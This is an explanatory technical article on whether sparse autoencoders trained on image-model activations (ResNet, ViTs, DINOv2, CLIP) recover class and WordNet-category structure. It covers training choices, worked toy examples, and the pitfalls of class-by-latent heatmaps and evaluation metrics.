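# Do sparse autoencoders trained on vision models reveal semantic structure among image classes?

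## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network using a few active units from a large set. Researchers have mostly used SAEs to study language models, and more recently to study vision models. SAEs are trained without class labels such as "corgi" or "bus". The question is whether their units nevertheless line up with image classes, and with the broader categories people sort those classes into, such as dogs or vehicles.

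There is some reason to think sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might reveal semantic structure among image classes. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs trained on the image encoder DINOv3 recovered labelled visual concepts better than k-means clustering and principal component analysis did, on almost every measure. But an SAE unit that picks out one kind of thing may not show how that kind relates to others.

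### From a picture to class scores

An image classifier turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), then uses it to give the image one score per class. ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a family of convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. ResNet-18, the 18-layer version, reduces a crop of 224×224 pixels layer by layer to a grid of 7×7 positions with 512 channels. It then averages each channel over the 49 positions to produce the *pooled activation*, a vector of 512 numbers for the whole image (2,048 in the 50-layer version). This averaging step, which comes from *Network In Network* (2013), discards spatial information, so the pooled activation can indicate that a pointed ear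 is somewhere in the picture, but not where.

The last layer has one set of 512 weights for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each number in the pooled activation by the matching weight and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Any information this layer uses to tell a corgi from a terrier must be in the 512 numbers in the pooled activation.

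Vision transformers (ViTs) also summarize an image as a single vector, but they compute it differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224×224-pixel image yields 196 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, and the network's layers repeatedly mix information between the vectors. One extra vector, the *class token*, belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. By the last layer it contains information from the patches, and its final state, which is 768 numbers long in ViT-Base, serves as the summary of the image. To fine-tune the network on a new set of classes, one replaces the output layer with a new linear layer, which computes scores much as ResNet's does.

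Here, *activation* means any such vector, computed for an image or a patch at a given layer. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses class tokens as inputs to the SAE, while *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses patch vectors. Because a patch may contain only sand or sky, an SAE given only patch vectors is probably less likely to produce units for whole classes.

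### Why not read the neurons directly?

Each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the images that produce its highest outputs and see what they have in common. This sometimes works. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that detects dog heads in any pose. But another neuron in the same network, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle feature, Olah's team generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that united them. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a similar neuron, from an ImageNet-trained network, that responds strongly to apples, sports and net-like patterns.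 Such neurons are usually called *polysemantic*.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of SAEs trained on a language model, describes it as two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, where a direction is a particular combination of neurons. The second is that networks fit in more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, a single neuron takes part in many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

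An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, the *sparse code*, in which most entries are zero. Each entry is a *latent*. For a ViT-Base model, Stevens and colleagues expanded 768 numbers into 24,576 latents. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector for each active (nonzero) latent, scaled by that latent's value. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation and discourages large or numerous latent values (the next section gives the equations). Researchers hope that each active latent stands for one thing, such as blue plumage in a picture of a bird, but training doesn't guarantee this because it favours sparse, accurate codes whether or not a person can make sense of them.

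It is also not always clear whether a neuron or a latent represents one concept or several. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport", which may mix two concepts or represent the broader concept of aviation. Similarly, a latent that is active on corgis and terriers could be an accidental mixture or a latent for dogs. Telling which requires a list of categories from outside the network, because the activations on those two classes are not enough. Even then, a latent that matches no category on the list is not necessarily a failure, because a network may use concepts with no natural human description, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

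### The classes and the tree above them

The outside list is nearly always WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet. The class Pembroke corgi is under corgi, which is under dog. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

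The organisers of the benchmark chose its classes so that none is an ancestor of another, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). So the benchmark has many breeds of dog but no class "dog". A latent for dogs in general would match no label in the dataset, which is a large part of why such latents are interesting. Researchers take labels for broader categories from the classes' ancestors in the tree. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) collects all the ancestors of each class and keeps those on a fixed list of 55, such as plant, tool and vehicle.

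The tree is also lopsided. More than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, while the person branch has only three classes (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. The organisers added most of the breeds in 2012, replacing 90 other classes, to test fine distinctions. A category latent is therefore easiest to find for dogs, and finding one is weak evidence about musical instruments or furniture.

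Some experiments use smaller datasets. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart: church, parachute, golf ball, gas pump, garbage truck, chain saw, French horn, cassette player, English springer and tench. Only the tench (a fish) and the springer (a dog) are animals. Imagenette can therefore be used to test whether latents pick out individual classes, but it has almost no broader categories for them to match. CIFAR-100 is better suited to testing categories because its 100 classes are divided into 20 groups of five, although the grouping has only one level.

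For illustration, a toy tree of seven classes will do:

```
object
├── animal
│   ├── dog: corgi, terrier, husky
│   └── cat: tabby, Siamese
└── vehicle: truck, bus
```

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that class structure appears in an SAE may mean any of three things. The *class claim* is that some latents are class-specific. For example, a latent might be active on huskies and hardly anything else. The *category claim* is that some shared latents, meaning those active on several classes, match a broader category. Such a latent might be active on corgis, terriers and huskies but on none of the other four classes. The *similarity claim* is that classes close together in the tree have similar sparse codes overall, so that the average code of corgis is nearer to that of terriers than to that of buses.

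Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. We can show this with invented codes for the seven classes. We compare two codes by their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they share no active latents and 1 when they are the same up to scale.

Suppose first that there are seven latents, one for each class. The class claim then holds perfectly. But no two classes share a latent, so no latent can match a category, and the corgi code has nothing in common with either the terrier code or the bus code.

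These latents could instead be replaced by four others. One is weak, with strength 1, and is active on the three dogs. The other three are strong, with strength 3, and follow the setting of the photograph. The first of these is active on corgis, Siamese cats and trucks, the second on terriers and buses, and the third on huskies and tabbies. The category claim holds because the weak latent matches the category dog exactly, but no latent belongs to a single class. The codes for a corgi and a truck are almost identical, because the setting latents are much stronger than the dog latent.

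The similarity claim can also hold alone, though the example is more contrived. Suppose three latents at strength 2 each respond to a different pair of dogs, a fourth at strength 1 responds to both cats and the husky, and a fifth at strength 1 responds to both vehicles and the corgi. Every latent covers several classes, but none matches a category, because each either omits a dog or includes a class from another category. Yet any two classes from the same category have more similar codes than any two from different categories.

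| Invented latents | Corgi and terrier | Corgi and truck | Tabby and Siamese | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 0 | 0 | 0 | Class claim only |
| Weak dog latent, strong setting latents | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | Category claim only |
| Overlapping latents | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1 | Similarity claim only |

Real SAEs contain a mixture of latents. In DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found some that were active on a single class, some on many dissimilar classes, and some across a whole category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. The section on categories covers how common the last kind is and how to score it.

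### Meaning, looks and how the network was trained

Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, and distance in the WordNet tree is a stand-in for it. Visual similarity is shared colour, texture and shape. In the toy tree, the two mostly go together. Corgis and terriers, for example, are both dogs, and both have fur, snouts and four legs. A latent that is active on all the dogs might therefore track semantic similarity or only visual similarity, and the tree alone is not enough to tell which.

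Sparse autoencoder latents can be grouped by visual resemblance or a shared word rather than by similar meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) builds hierarchies out of latents from CLIP, a model that learns from images together with text. One hierarchy grouped angels with various birds, probably because of the wings and feathers. Another grouped swimming pools and fishing ponds with billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables don't look alike or have similar meanings, but English uses the word "pool" for both, and the paper attributes the grouping to the text in CLIP's training.

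This is why it matters which kind of network the activations come from. ResNet, the later convolutional network ConvNeXt and fine-tuned ViTs are *supervised classifiers*, trained to tell classes apart using images that people have labelled. Class-specific latents are therefore not very surprising in these networks, even though the SAE itself never receives a label. Category latents are more informative, because the label "corgi" doesn't indicate that a corgi is closer to a terrier than to a bus. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports that a trained ResNet's features are so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them becomes trivial. If so, a low reconstruction error on ImageNet is little evidence of the SAE's quality.

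DINOv2 is a *self-supervised encoder*, which learns from images alone. If its latents follow classes or categories, the most likely source is regularities in the images. CLIP is an *image-text encoder*, trained to move the vector of each image towards the vector of its caption. Captions often contain words like "dog" and "truck", so some of the categories in CLIP may come from language.

Stevens and colleagues argue that the choice of encoder makes a large difference. They found a CLIP latent that was active on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon collisions, whereas the closest DINOv2 latent missed some of the examples. Another CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana Beach. A DINOv2 latent also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The researchers picked these few examples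 by hand, and failing to find a counterpart in one DINOv2 SAE does not show that DINOv2 lacks the concept. Grandien and colleagues used broader measures of hierarchy and saw much the same trends across encoders. They concluded that the main obstacles lie in how people train SAEs. The encoder may affect which things are grouped together more than whether any grouping appears.

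## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on image-model activations?

Researchers train an SAE on activations from a trained image model, which stays unchanged. They choose a layer and which of its vectors to use, run a large set of images through the model, and store those vectors. They often rescale the vectors, then train the SAE to reconstruct them and check how accurately it does so. Each of these choices can affect whether the SAE's latents seem to follow image classes.

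### Choosing a layer

Researchers studying classes usually train the SAE on a late layer, because late layers carry more information about what an image shows. DINOv2's class token, for example, starts out the same for every image, so an SAE could reconstruct its starting value from a constant, without using any latents. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson's team trained an SAE on each layer of DINOv2 and found little latent activity in the early ones. In their work on the ImageNet hierarchy, Olson and colleagues also found that the class token gains category information from layer to layer.

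In a supervised classifier, classes are easy to find in the last activation, because the output layer computes the class scores directly from it and training has already pushed images of different classes apart. Class-specific latents would be more surprising several layers earlier. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used the last activation of a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette.

### Pooled activations, class tokens and patches

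Besides discarding position, pooling can hide the difference between a small, distinct part and a weak pattern across the whole picture. Suppose one of ResNet-18's 512 channels responds to pointed ears, with a value of 10 at two of the 49 positions and 0 elsewhere. Its pooled value is about 0.41, the same as if the value were 0.41 at every position.

Some information about parts can survive pooling. Flovik used gradients to find which regions of a golf-ball picture drove each latent of an SAE trained on pooled activations. The strongest latent corresponded to the whole golf ball, a weaker one to its surface texture, and two others to parts of the golf club. This is a single picture, so it doesn't show how often such part-like latents appear.

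An SAE can instead be trained on unpooled activations, with a separate vector for each image position. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt to classify aircraft and then trained an SAE on the position vectors from its final stage. Several latents matched recognisable aircraft structures, though Sharma judged this by eye. SAEs trained on patch vectors from vision transformers can also have latents that match parts of an object. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) describes a CLIP ViT-B/16 latent that is active on a blue jay's wing and whose other top patches all show blue feathers. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on DINOv3 activations identified anatomical structures in ecological images without part labels.

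Patch vectors are less convenient for studying classes, because ImageNet has one label per image and a patch SAE produces one code per patch, so researchers have to combine the codes. Taking each latent's maximum over the patches records whether it was active anywhere, while taking the mean gives more weight to latents for sky, grass and other things that fill much of the image. A class token avoids this choice because each image has only one. One of the first SAEs for vision models, from 2024 (the *2024 CLIP SAE* below), used the class token of CLIP ViT-Large so that its latents would reflect the whole image.

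### Storing and rescaling the activations

Keeping one vector per image also saves storage. At four bytes per number, the ViT-Base class tokens for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 4 GB, while all 196 patch vectors per image would take about 770 GB. Some researchers therefore keep only a few random patches from each image. Others use every vector. For example, each SAE in *CLIP ViT L scope*, a public collection, was trained on 1.2 billion vectors from 4.5 million images, with 257 vectors (256 patches and a class token) per image.

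Researchers often rescale the activations before training. In their language-model study, Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length of a vector equalled its number of dimensions. This makes the strength of the sparsity penalty easier to set. If activations double in size, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but a penalty on the sizes of the latents only doubles, so the same penalty setting is effectively half as strong. Neither *SALVE* nor *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports a rescaling step, so their penalty settings are hard to compare.

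### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with d numbers and z its sparse code with n numbers. The expansion factor is n divided by d. The standard SAE computes:

```
encoder:  z  = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:  x' = W_dec z + b_dec
loss:     L  = ||x − x'||² + λ (|z_1| + |z_2| + ... + |z_n|)
```

The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, W_enc, and adds a bias for each latent. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder outputs x', the rebuilt activation. Each column of its matrix, W_dec, is the fixed vector for one latent, called its *decoder direction*. Training adjusts the weights and biases by gradient descent to lower the loss, which is the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ.

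The L1 penalty produces zeros because it pushes small latents towards zero as strongly as large ones. A penalty on squared values would weaken as a latent shrank, leaving many small values. However, the SAE could halve the L1 penalty without changing x' by halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Many implementations prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions.

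Flovik's SAE has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative as well as positive. The L1 penalty pushes most of them close to zero but not exactly to zero. A count of non-zero latents would therefore be a poor measure of how sparse its codes are.

### One activation, worked through

In this invented example, a corgi image has the activation x = (3, 4.5), and the SAE has four latents, for an expansion factor of 2. Any names are only for the reader, because the SAE has no labels. For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and the decoder bias is zero.

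| Latent | Weights and direction | Weights times x | Encoder bias | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Corgi | (0, 1) | 4.5 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| Dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 | −0.5 | 4.9 |
| Vehicle | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The sparse code is (0, 0.5, 4.9, 0), so two latents are active. The decoder computes 0.5 × (0, 1) + 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 4.42). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, and the latents add up to 5.4. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 1.09.

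If we switch off the corgi latent, the rebuilt activation becomes (2.94, 3.92), the error rises to 0.34, and the penalty falls to 0.98. The loss rises to 1.32, so the corgi latent is worth keeping. With λ = 2, however, the loss is 10.81 with the corgi latent and 10.14 without it, so the stronger penalty favours the code that records only "dog".

This is one way a training setting can affect whether an SAE appears to reveal semantic structure among classes. Flovik saw something similar in real SAEs. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, several latents were active for a single class, and when it was too strong, some class-specific latents never activated.

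The example also shows *shrinkage*, a side effect of the L1 penalty that makes latent values too small even when the SAE has found the right directions. A dog latent of 5 and a corgi latent of 0.5 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but at λ = 0.2 the loss would be 1.10, compared with 1.09 for the imperfect code.

### TopK, Gated and JumpReLU

Three common variants change how the SAE decides which latents are active.

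**TopK** keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that penalty causes. The version that Olson's team used also has no encoder bias. In the example, TopK with k = 1 would keep only the dog latent, at 5.4. The drawback is that a plain picture of a golf ball gets as many active latents as a picture of a crowded street.

For each latent, gated SAEs compute one number that determines whether it is active and another that determines how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies to the first number, so it has less effect on the strength of active latents.

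**JumpReLU** gives each latent a threshold learned during training. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. With a threshold of 1 in the example, the corgi latent would become zero and the dog latent would stay at 4.9.

The choice between ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs may not matter much for classes. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, TopK reconstructed activations well for images unlike those in ImageNet, but the three variants differed little in classification using their codes. Flovik expects all three to separate latents better than the simple linear SAE on larger datasets, but did not test them.

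### Settings in the main studies

| SAE | Activation | Encoder and latents | Sparsity setting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flovik, ResNet-18 | Pooled, 512 numbers | Linear, signed latents; number not reported | λ = 0.001 | Imagenette; 1,000 epochs, batches of 32 |
| Flovik, ViT-B/16 | Class token, 768 numbers | Linear, signed latents; number not reported | λ = 0.01 | Imagenette; 1,000 epochs, batches of 16 |
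| *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* | One vector per image from DINOv2, CLIP or ResNet | ReLU, TopK or Gated; expansion factor 8, 16 or 32 | λ from 0.1 to 100, or k from 4 to 256 | ImageNet; 3 epochs, batches of 64 |
| 2024 CLIP SAE | Class token of ViT-Large, 1,024 numbers | ReLU; expansion factor 64 | λ = 0.00008, giving an L0 of about 26 | ImageNet |

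An epoch is one pass through the training images. Flovik's 1,000 epochs on Imagenette, which has fewer than 10,000 training images, process fewer images, counting repeats, than 10 epochs on ImageNet, which has over a million.

These settings are also meant to prevent *dead latents*, which never, or almost never, activate. When ReLU sets a latent to zero for an image, the latent receives no training signal from that image, so a latent that is zero for every image cannot recover. Olson's team increased λ gradually over the first 5% of training to reduce the problem. The 2024 CLIP SAE used *ghost gradients*, an extra loss term that gives inactive latents a training signal.

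### Width and training images

A wider SAE can make finer distinctions. In language models, researchers have found that a single latent for a broad concept in a small SAE may split into several narrower latents in a larger one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) discusses this effect, known as *feature splitting*. If the same happens with images, a narrow SAE might have one latent for dogs where a wide one has separate latents for corgis, terriers and huskies. The lack of a dog latent in the wide SAE would then reflect its width more than the image model.

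Pach et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored how closely each unit keeps to a single concept. They found that sparsity and width influenced the score most, but that SAE latents scored higher than the original neurons even when the SAE was no wider than the layer. Sparse training therefore seems to separate concepts without added width.

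A *Matryoshka* SAE is trained at several widths at once. It reconstructs each activation several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that include it. This encourages the first group to represent broad concepts and the latents added later to represent details, but it does not guarantee a deep hierarchy. When Grandien and colleagues compared SAE types, every type except ActMSAE, a Matryoshka variant, produced hierarchies of only two levels.

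The training images also limit what an SAE learns. Training doesn't reward an SAE for learning a latent for something its images never show, even if the image model can represent it. Imagenette has one dog class, so an SAE trained on it gains little from having separate "dog" and "English springer" latents. In ImageNet, by contrast, dogs appear in more than one picture in ten, so a dog latent is often useful.

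The images also affect what a latent appears to represent. The 2024 CLIP SAE had a latent for Italian things whose top images included a surprising number of ambulances. The researcher attributed this to the dataset, because ImageNet has an ambulance class but no class for Italy.

More latents were active on several classes when Flovik moved from Imagenette, which has 10 classes, to CIFAR-100, which has 100. Flovik used the same SAE settings for both datasets, so it is unclear how much of this sharing comes from the image classifier and how much from an SAE that was too simple for 100 classes.

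### Checks to make before interpreting the latents

The most basic check is how well the SAE reconstructs activations, preferably for images not used in training. Researchers often report *explained variance*, which is 100% for perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always returns the average activation. The 2024 CLIP SAE reached 86%. Because explained variance is based on squared error, it does not show whether the missing 14% is irrelevant or includes the small differences that separate two breeds of terrier.

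One can also put the rebuilt activations back into the image model and measure how its performance changes. With the 2024 CLIP SAE, CLIP got slightly better at matching ImageNet pictures to their labels, with its loss falling from 1.895 to 1.775. A plausible explanation is that CLIP learned from a much wider range of images than ImageNet contains, and the SAE removed information that doesn't help on ImageNet. If so, the improvement is a sign that the SAE didn't fully reconstruct CLIP's activations.

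The typical L0, or average number of active latents, depends on where the activations come from. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparsity patterns in CLIP differ between layers and between types of token, so a good L0 for class tokens may be a poor target for patches. The average can also hide extreme cases. A narrower version of the 2024 CLIP SAE, with an expansion factor of 16, had an L0 of about 26, but one image activated 6,458 of its latents, or 39% of the total.

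A count of dead latents can understate how many latents are uninformative. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, the model card of an SAE for a smaller CLIP model, lists no dead latents among 49,152. In another CLIP SAE, with 81,920 latents and 5 million training images from the web, about 26% were dead. The 2024 CLIP SAE had no dead latents in a test on 524,288 images, but the vast majority of its latents belonged to a cluster that activated rarely and weakly, on images from apparently random classes. The encoder weights of these latents pointed in nearly the same direction, so the SAE in effect had thousands of copies of one uninformative latent. Cutting the number of latents to a quarter gave similar results.

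A low activation rate alone does not identify such latents, because a perfect latent for one of ImageNet's 1,000 roughly equal-sized classes, such as the Pembroke corgi, would also be active on only about one image in 1,000. *Label entropy*, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over the classes, can help tell the two apart. It is 0 bits for a latent active on one class and about 10 bits for one spread evenly over all 1,000. Near-silent latents can make up most of the total, so anyone who reports class-specific latents as a share of all latents should first decide how to treat them.

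The last check is whether the codes still contain the information needed to tell classes apart. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson et al.) trained one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the sparse codes, using an expansion factor of 8 and λ = 0.5. It tested both on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on several harder sets, including ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions).

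| Image model | ImageNet accuracy, activations → codes | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23% → 83.84% | 58.19% → 61.83% | 75.15% → 66.31% |
| CLIP | 79.67% → 81.85% | 42.07% → 39.56% | 57.54% → 55.77% |
| ResNet | 80.14% → 78.28% | 5.00% → 2.61% | 27.34% → 23.21% |

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the codes did slightly better than the activations for DINOv2 and CLIP. The SAE computes the code from the activation alone, so it can't have added information about the image and must have made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. SAEs with λ = 0 gave results similar to those of the original activations, so the code's greater length probably doesn't fully explain the gain. The researchers suggest that training the SAE on ImageNet may have helped. They lacked the computing power to tune the classifiers thoroughly, so the gain of 0.61 points for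 DINOv2 is weak evidence. The fall of almost 9 points on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence, and suggests that the codes lost something that matters for drawings and sculptures.

ResNet was the exception. The researchers found its activations trivially easy to reconstruct, but its codes gave lower accuracy on every test set. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the codes preserve class information. Part of the drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, because ResNet's training had already arranged its activations for a linear classifier and left the SAE little to improve.

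A linear classifier can also reach high accuracy by combining hundreds of latents that mean nothing individually, so high accuracy does not show that individual latents stand for classes. When the same team trained the classifier on the encoder's output before the activation function had set any latents to zero, accuracy rose for SAEs with a strong sparsity penalty. The encoder in those SAEs had kept much of the class information, but the activation function then removed it.

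## What does a class-by-latent heatmap show?

A class-by-latent heatmap is a grid with one row per class and one column per latent. The colour of each cell usually shows the latent's average value on images of that class. If an SAE has a latent for corgis, its column should be dark in the corgi row and pale elsewhere, while the column for a dog latent should be dark in every dog row. Heatmaps are easy to misread because the choice of statistic, colour scale, latents and their order can each create or hide apparent structure.

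### Building the grid

Each row of the grid is a *class mean code*, the average sparse code over all images of a class. If a class has N images with codes z_1 to z_N, its mean code is:

```
m = (z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_N) / N
```

Take four classes from the toy tree (corgi, terrier, tabby and truck) and an invented SAE with five latents. Suppose there are four corgi images:

| Corgi image | Outdoors | Dog | Corgi | Tabby | Wheel |
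|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last line is the corgi row of the heatmap. Doing the same for the other classes might give this grid:

| Class | Outdoors | Dog | Corgi | Tabby | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
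| Tabby | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truck | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers support the class claim for three latents (corgi, tabby and wheel) and the category claim for one (dog). But with a colour scale from white at 0 to black at 9, a reader would mostly see the outdoors column, and the tabby latent's only non-zero cell would be almost white.

### Rescaling, selecting and sorting

A common remedy is to divide each column by its largest value, so that every latent reaches 1 somewhere. Alternatively, one can divide each row by its largest value. The same cells then look quite different:

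| Images and latent | Mean | Divided by column maximum | Divided by row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby images, tabby latent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Tabby images, outdoors latent | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Truck images, outdoors latent | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Corgi images, dog latent | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |

Column scaling makes the class-specific latents visible but hides how weak they are. A latent that averages 0.001 on one class and 0 on the rest would look just as dark as the dog latent. Row scaling shows which latents dominate each class. But it makes the outdoors latent look equally strong on tabbies and trucks, although its mean is three times higher on trucks.

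An SAE often has thousands of latents, so researchers usually plot only some of them. Suppose we rank latents by the share of their column total that comes from a single class. The corgi, tabby and wheel latents each score 100%, the dog latent 50% and the outdoors latent 38%. If we plot only the top three, each column is active for only one class, the terrier row is blank, and the plot omits the dog latent, which was the only evidence of a category. A heatmap of the most class-selective latents therefore can't show how common class-specific latents are, and it tends to hide the shared ones.

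Ordering the columns by the class on which each latent is strongest lines up the dark cells along a diagonal. This makes real structure easier to see, but selecting and sorting latents can also produce a diagonal from noise.

To see this, imagine 30 latents that have nothing to do with the four classes, and fill each cell with the roll of a die. The chance that every class gets at least one six is about 98%. For each class we pick a latent with a six and put the four latents in the same order as the classes. Then we roll again for the same cells. The arrows show the first and second rolls:

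| Class | Latent 17 | Latent 4 | Latent 22 | Latent 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 6 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 3 → 6 |
| Terrier | 5 → 2 | 6 → 5 | 1 → 4 | 4 → 3 |
| Tabby | 3 → 6 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 2 | 2 → 5 |
| Truck | 4 → 3 | 5 → 2 | 3 → 4 | 6 → 4 |

The first rolls have a diagonal of sixes, while the other cells average 3.5. On the second roll the diagonal averages 3.5 as well.

In a real heatmap, averaging over many images reduces noise, but it doesn't help much with latents that are rarely active. A latent that is active on only one image gets a perfect selectivity score because it is active on only one class. An SAE with thousands of rarely active latents can have many of these.

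A block covering the dog rows is much better evidence for the category claim if we fix the row order in advance from WordNet than if we cluster the classes by their codes. Clustering will produce some blocks whatever the data.

### Held-out images and shuffled labels

To test a heatmap on held-out images, we choose and order the latents using one set of images, then draw the heatmap from another set with the same latents in the same order. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) separates selection from testing in this way. It uses 50 training images per class to pick the one or five latents that best distinguish each class, then scores them on the full validation or test set. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a latent picks out a class across all thresholds.

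A second test is to shuffle the labels. We keep the codes, reassign the class labels to images at random, and repeat the whole procedure, including selection and sorting. The resulting diagonal is what we would expect by chance. If we shuffled only after choosing the latents, we would underestimate how strong a diagonal chance can produce.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) examined several SAEs trained without labels on CLIP's ImageNet activations. It gave each latent a class profile made up of its pointwise mutual information with each class, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the latent was active on that class than on images in general. The average cosine similarity between a latent's profile on the training images and its profile on the validation images was 0.56 for a standard ReLU SAE, 0.20 for TopK and 0.09 for a Matryoshka SAE.

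Latents that were never active on the validation images probably explain much of this shortfall, because they had no validation profile to match. About a third of the standard SAE's latents were silent in this way, but its median similarity was 0.85, so most of its latents had fairly stable class profiles. In the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, more than half of the latents were silent on the validation images, so a heatmap made only from training images would include many columns that could not be reproduced on validation images.

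Neither test rules out a real but misleading correlation. Golf balls often lie on grass, so a latent that detects grass could have a dark cell in the golf-ball row on both training and held-out images, and the cell would fade if we shuffled the labels.

### What the mean leaves out

Suppose one latent has a value of 10 on a tenth of corgi images and 0 on the rest, while another has a value of 1 on every corgi image. Both have a mean of 1, so their cells have the same colour. The first might respond to corgis wearing hats, and the second to something all corgis have in common.

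Two numbers separate these cases: the latent's *firing frequency*, which is the share of images on which it is active, and its average value on those images. Their product is the ordinary mean, which is 1 for both latents (0.1 × 10 for the first and 1 × 1 for the second). Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, calculated both numbers for an SAE trained on CLIP's patch vectors and class tokens. They could not interpret many of the latents that were rarely and weakly active and whose activity was scattered over many classes. They found more interpretable latents among those that were active often and strongly.

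Lim and colleagues built class-level codes by counting the patches on which each latent exceeded a small threshold, then adding up the counts over all images of a class. Using counts instead of averages prevents a few extreme values from dominating, but it favours latents for things that fill much of the picture. A latent for sky could outscore one for a dog's nose, even if the nose is what identifies the class.

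A high firing frequency on corgis still doesn't make a latent specific to corgis. For that we need to treat "the latent is active" as a prediction that the image shows a corgi:

- *Precision* is the share of images activating the latent that show corgis.
- *Recall* is the share of corgi images that activate the latent, which is the same as its firing frequency on corgis.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are.

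With 100 images in each of the seven toy classes, four invented latents would score as follows for corgis:

| Images activating the latent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 corgis and 10 terriers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 corgis | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All 300 dogs | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All 700 images | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

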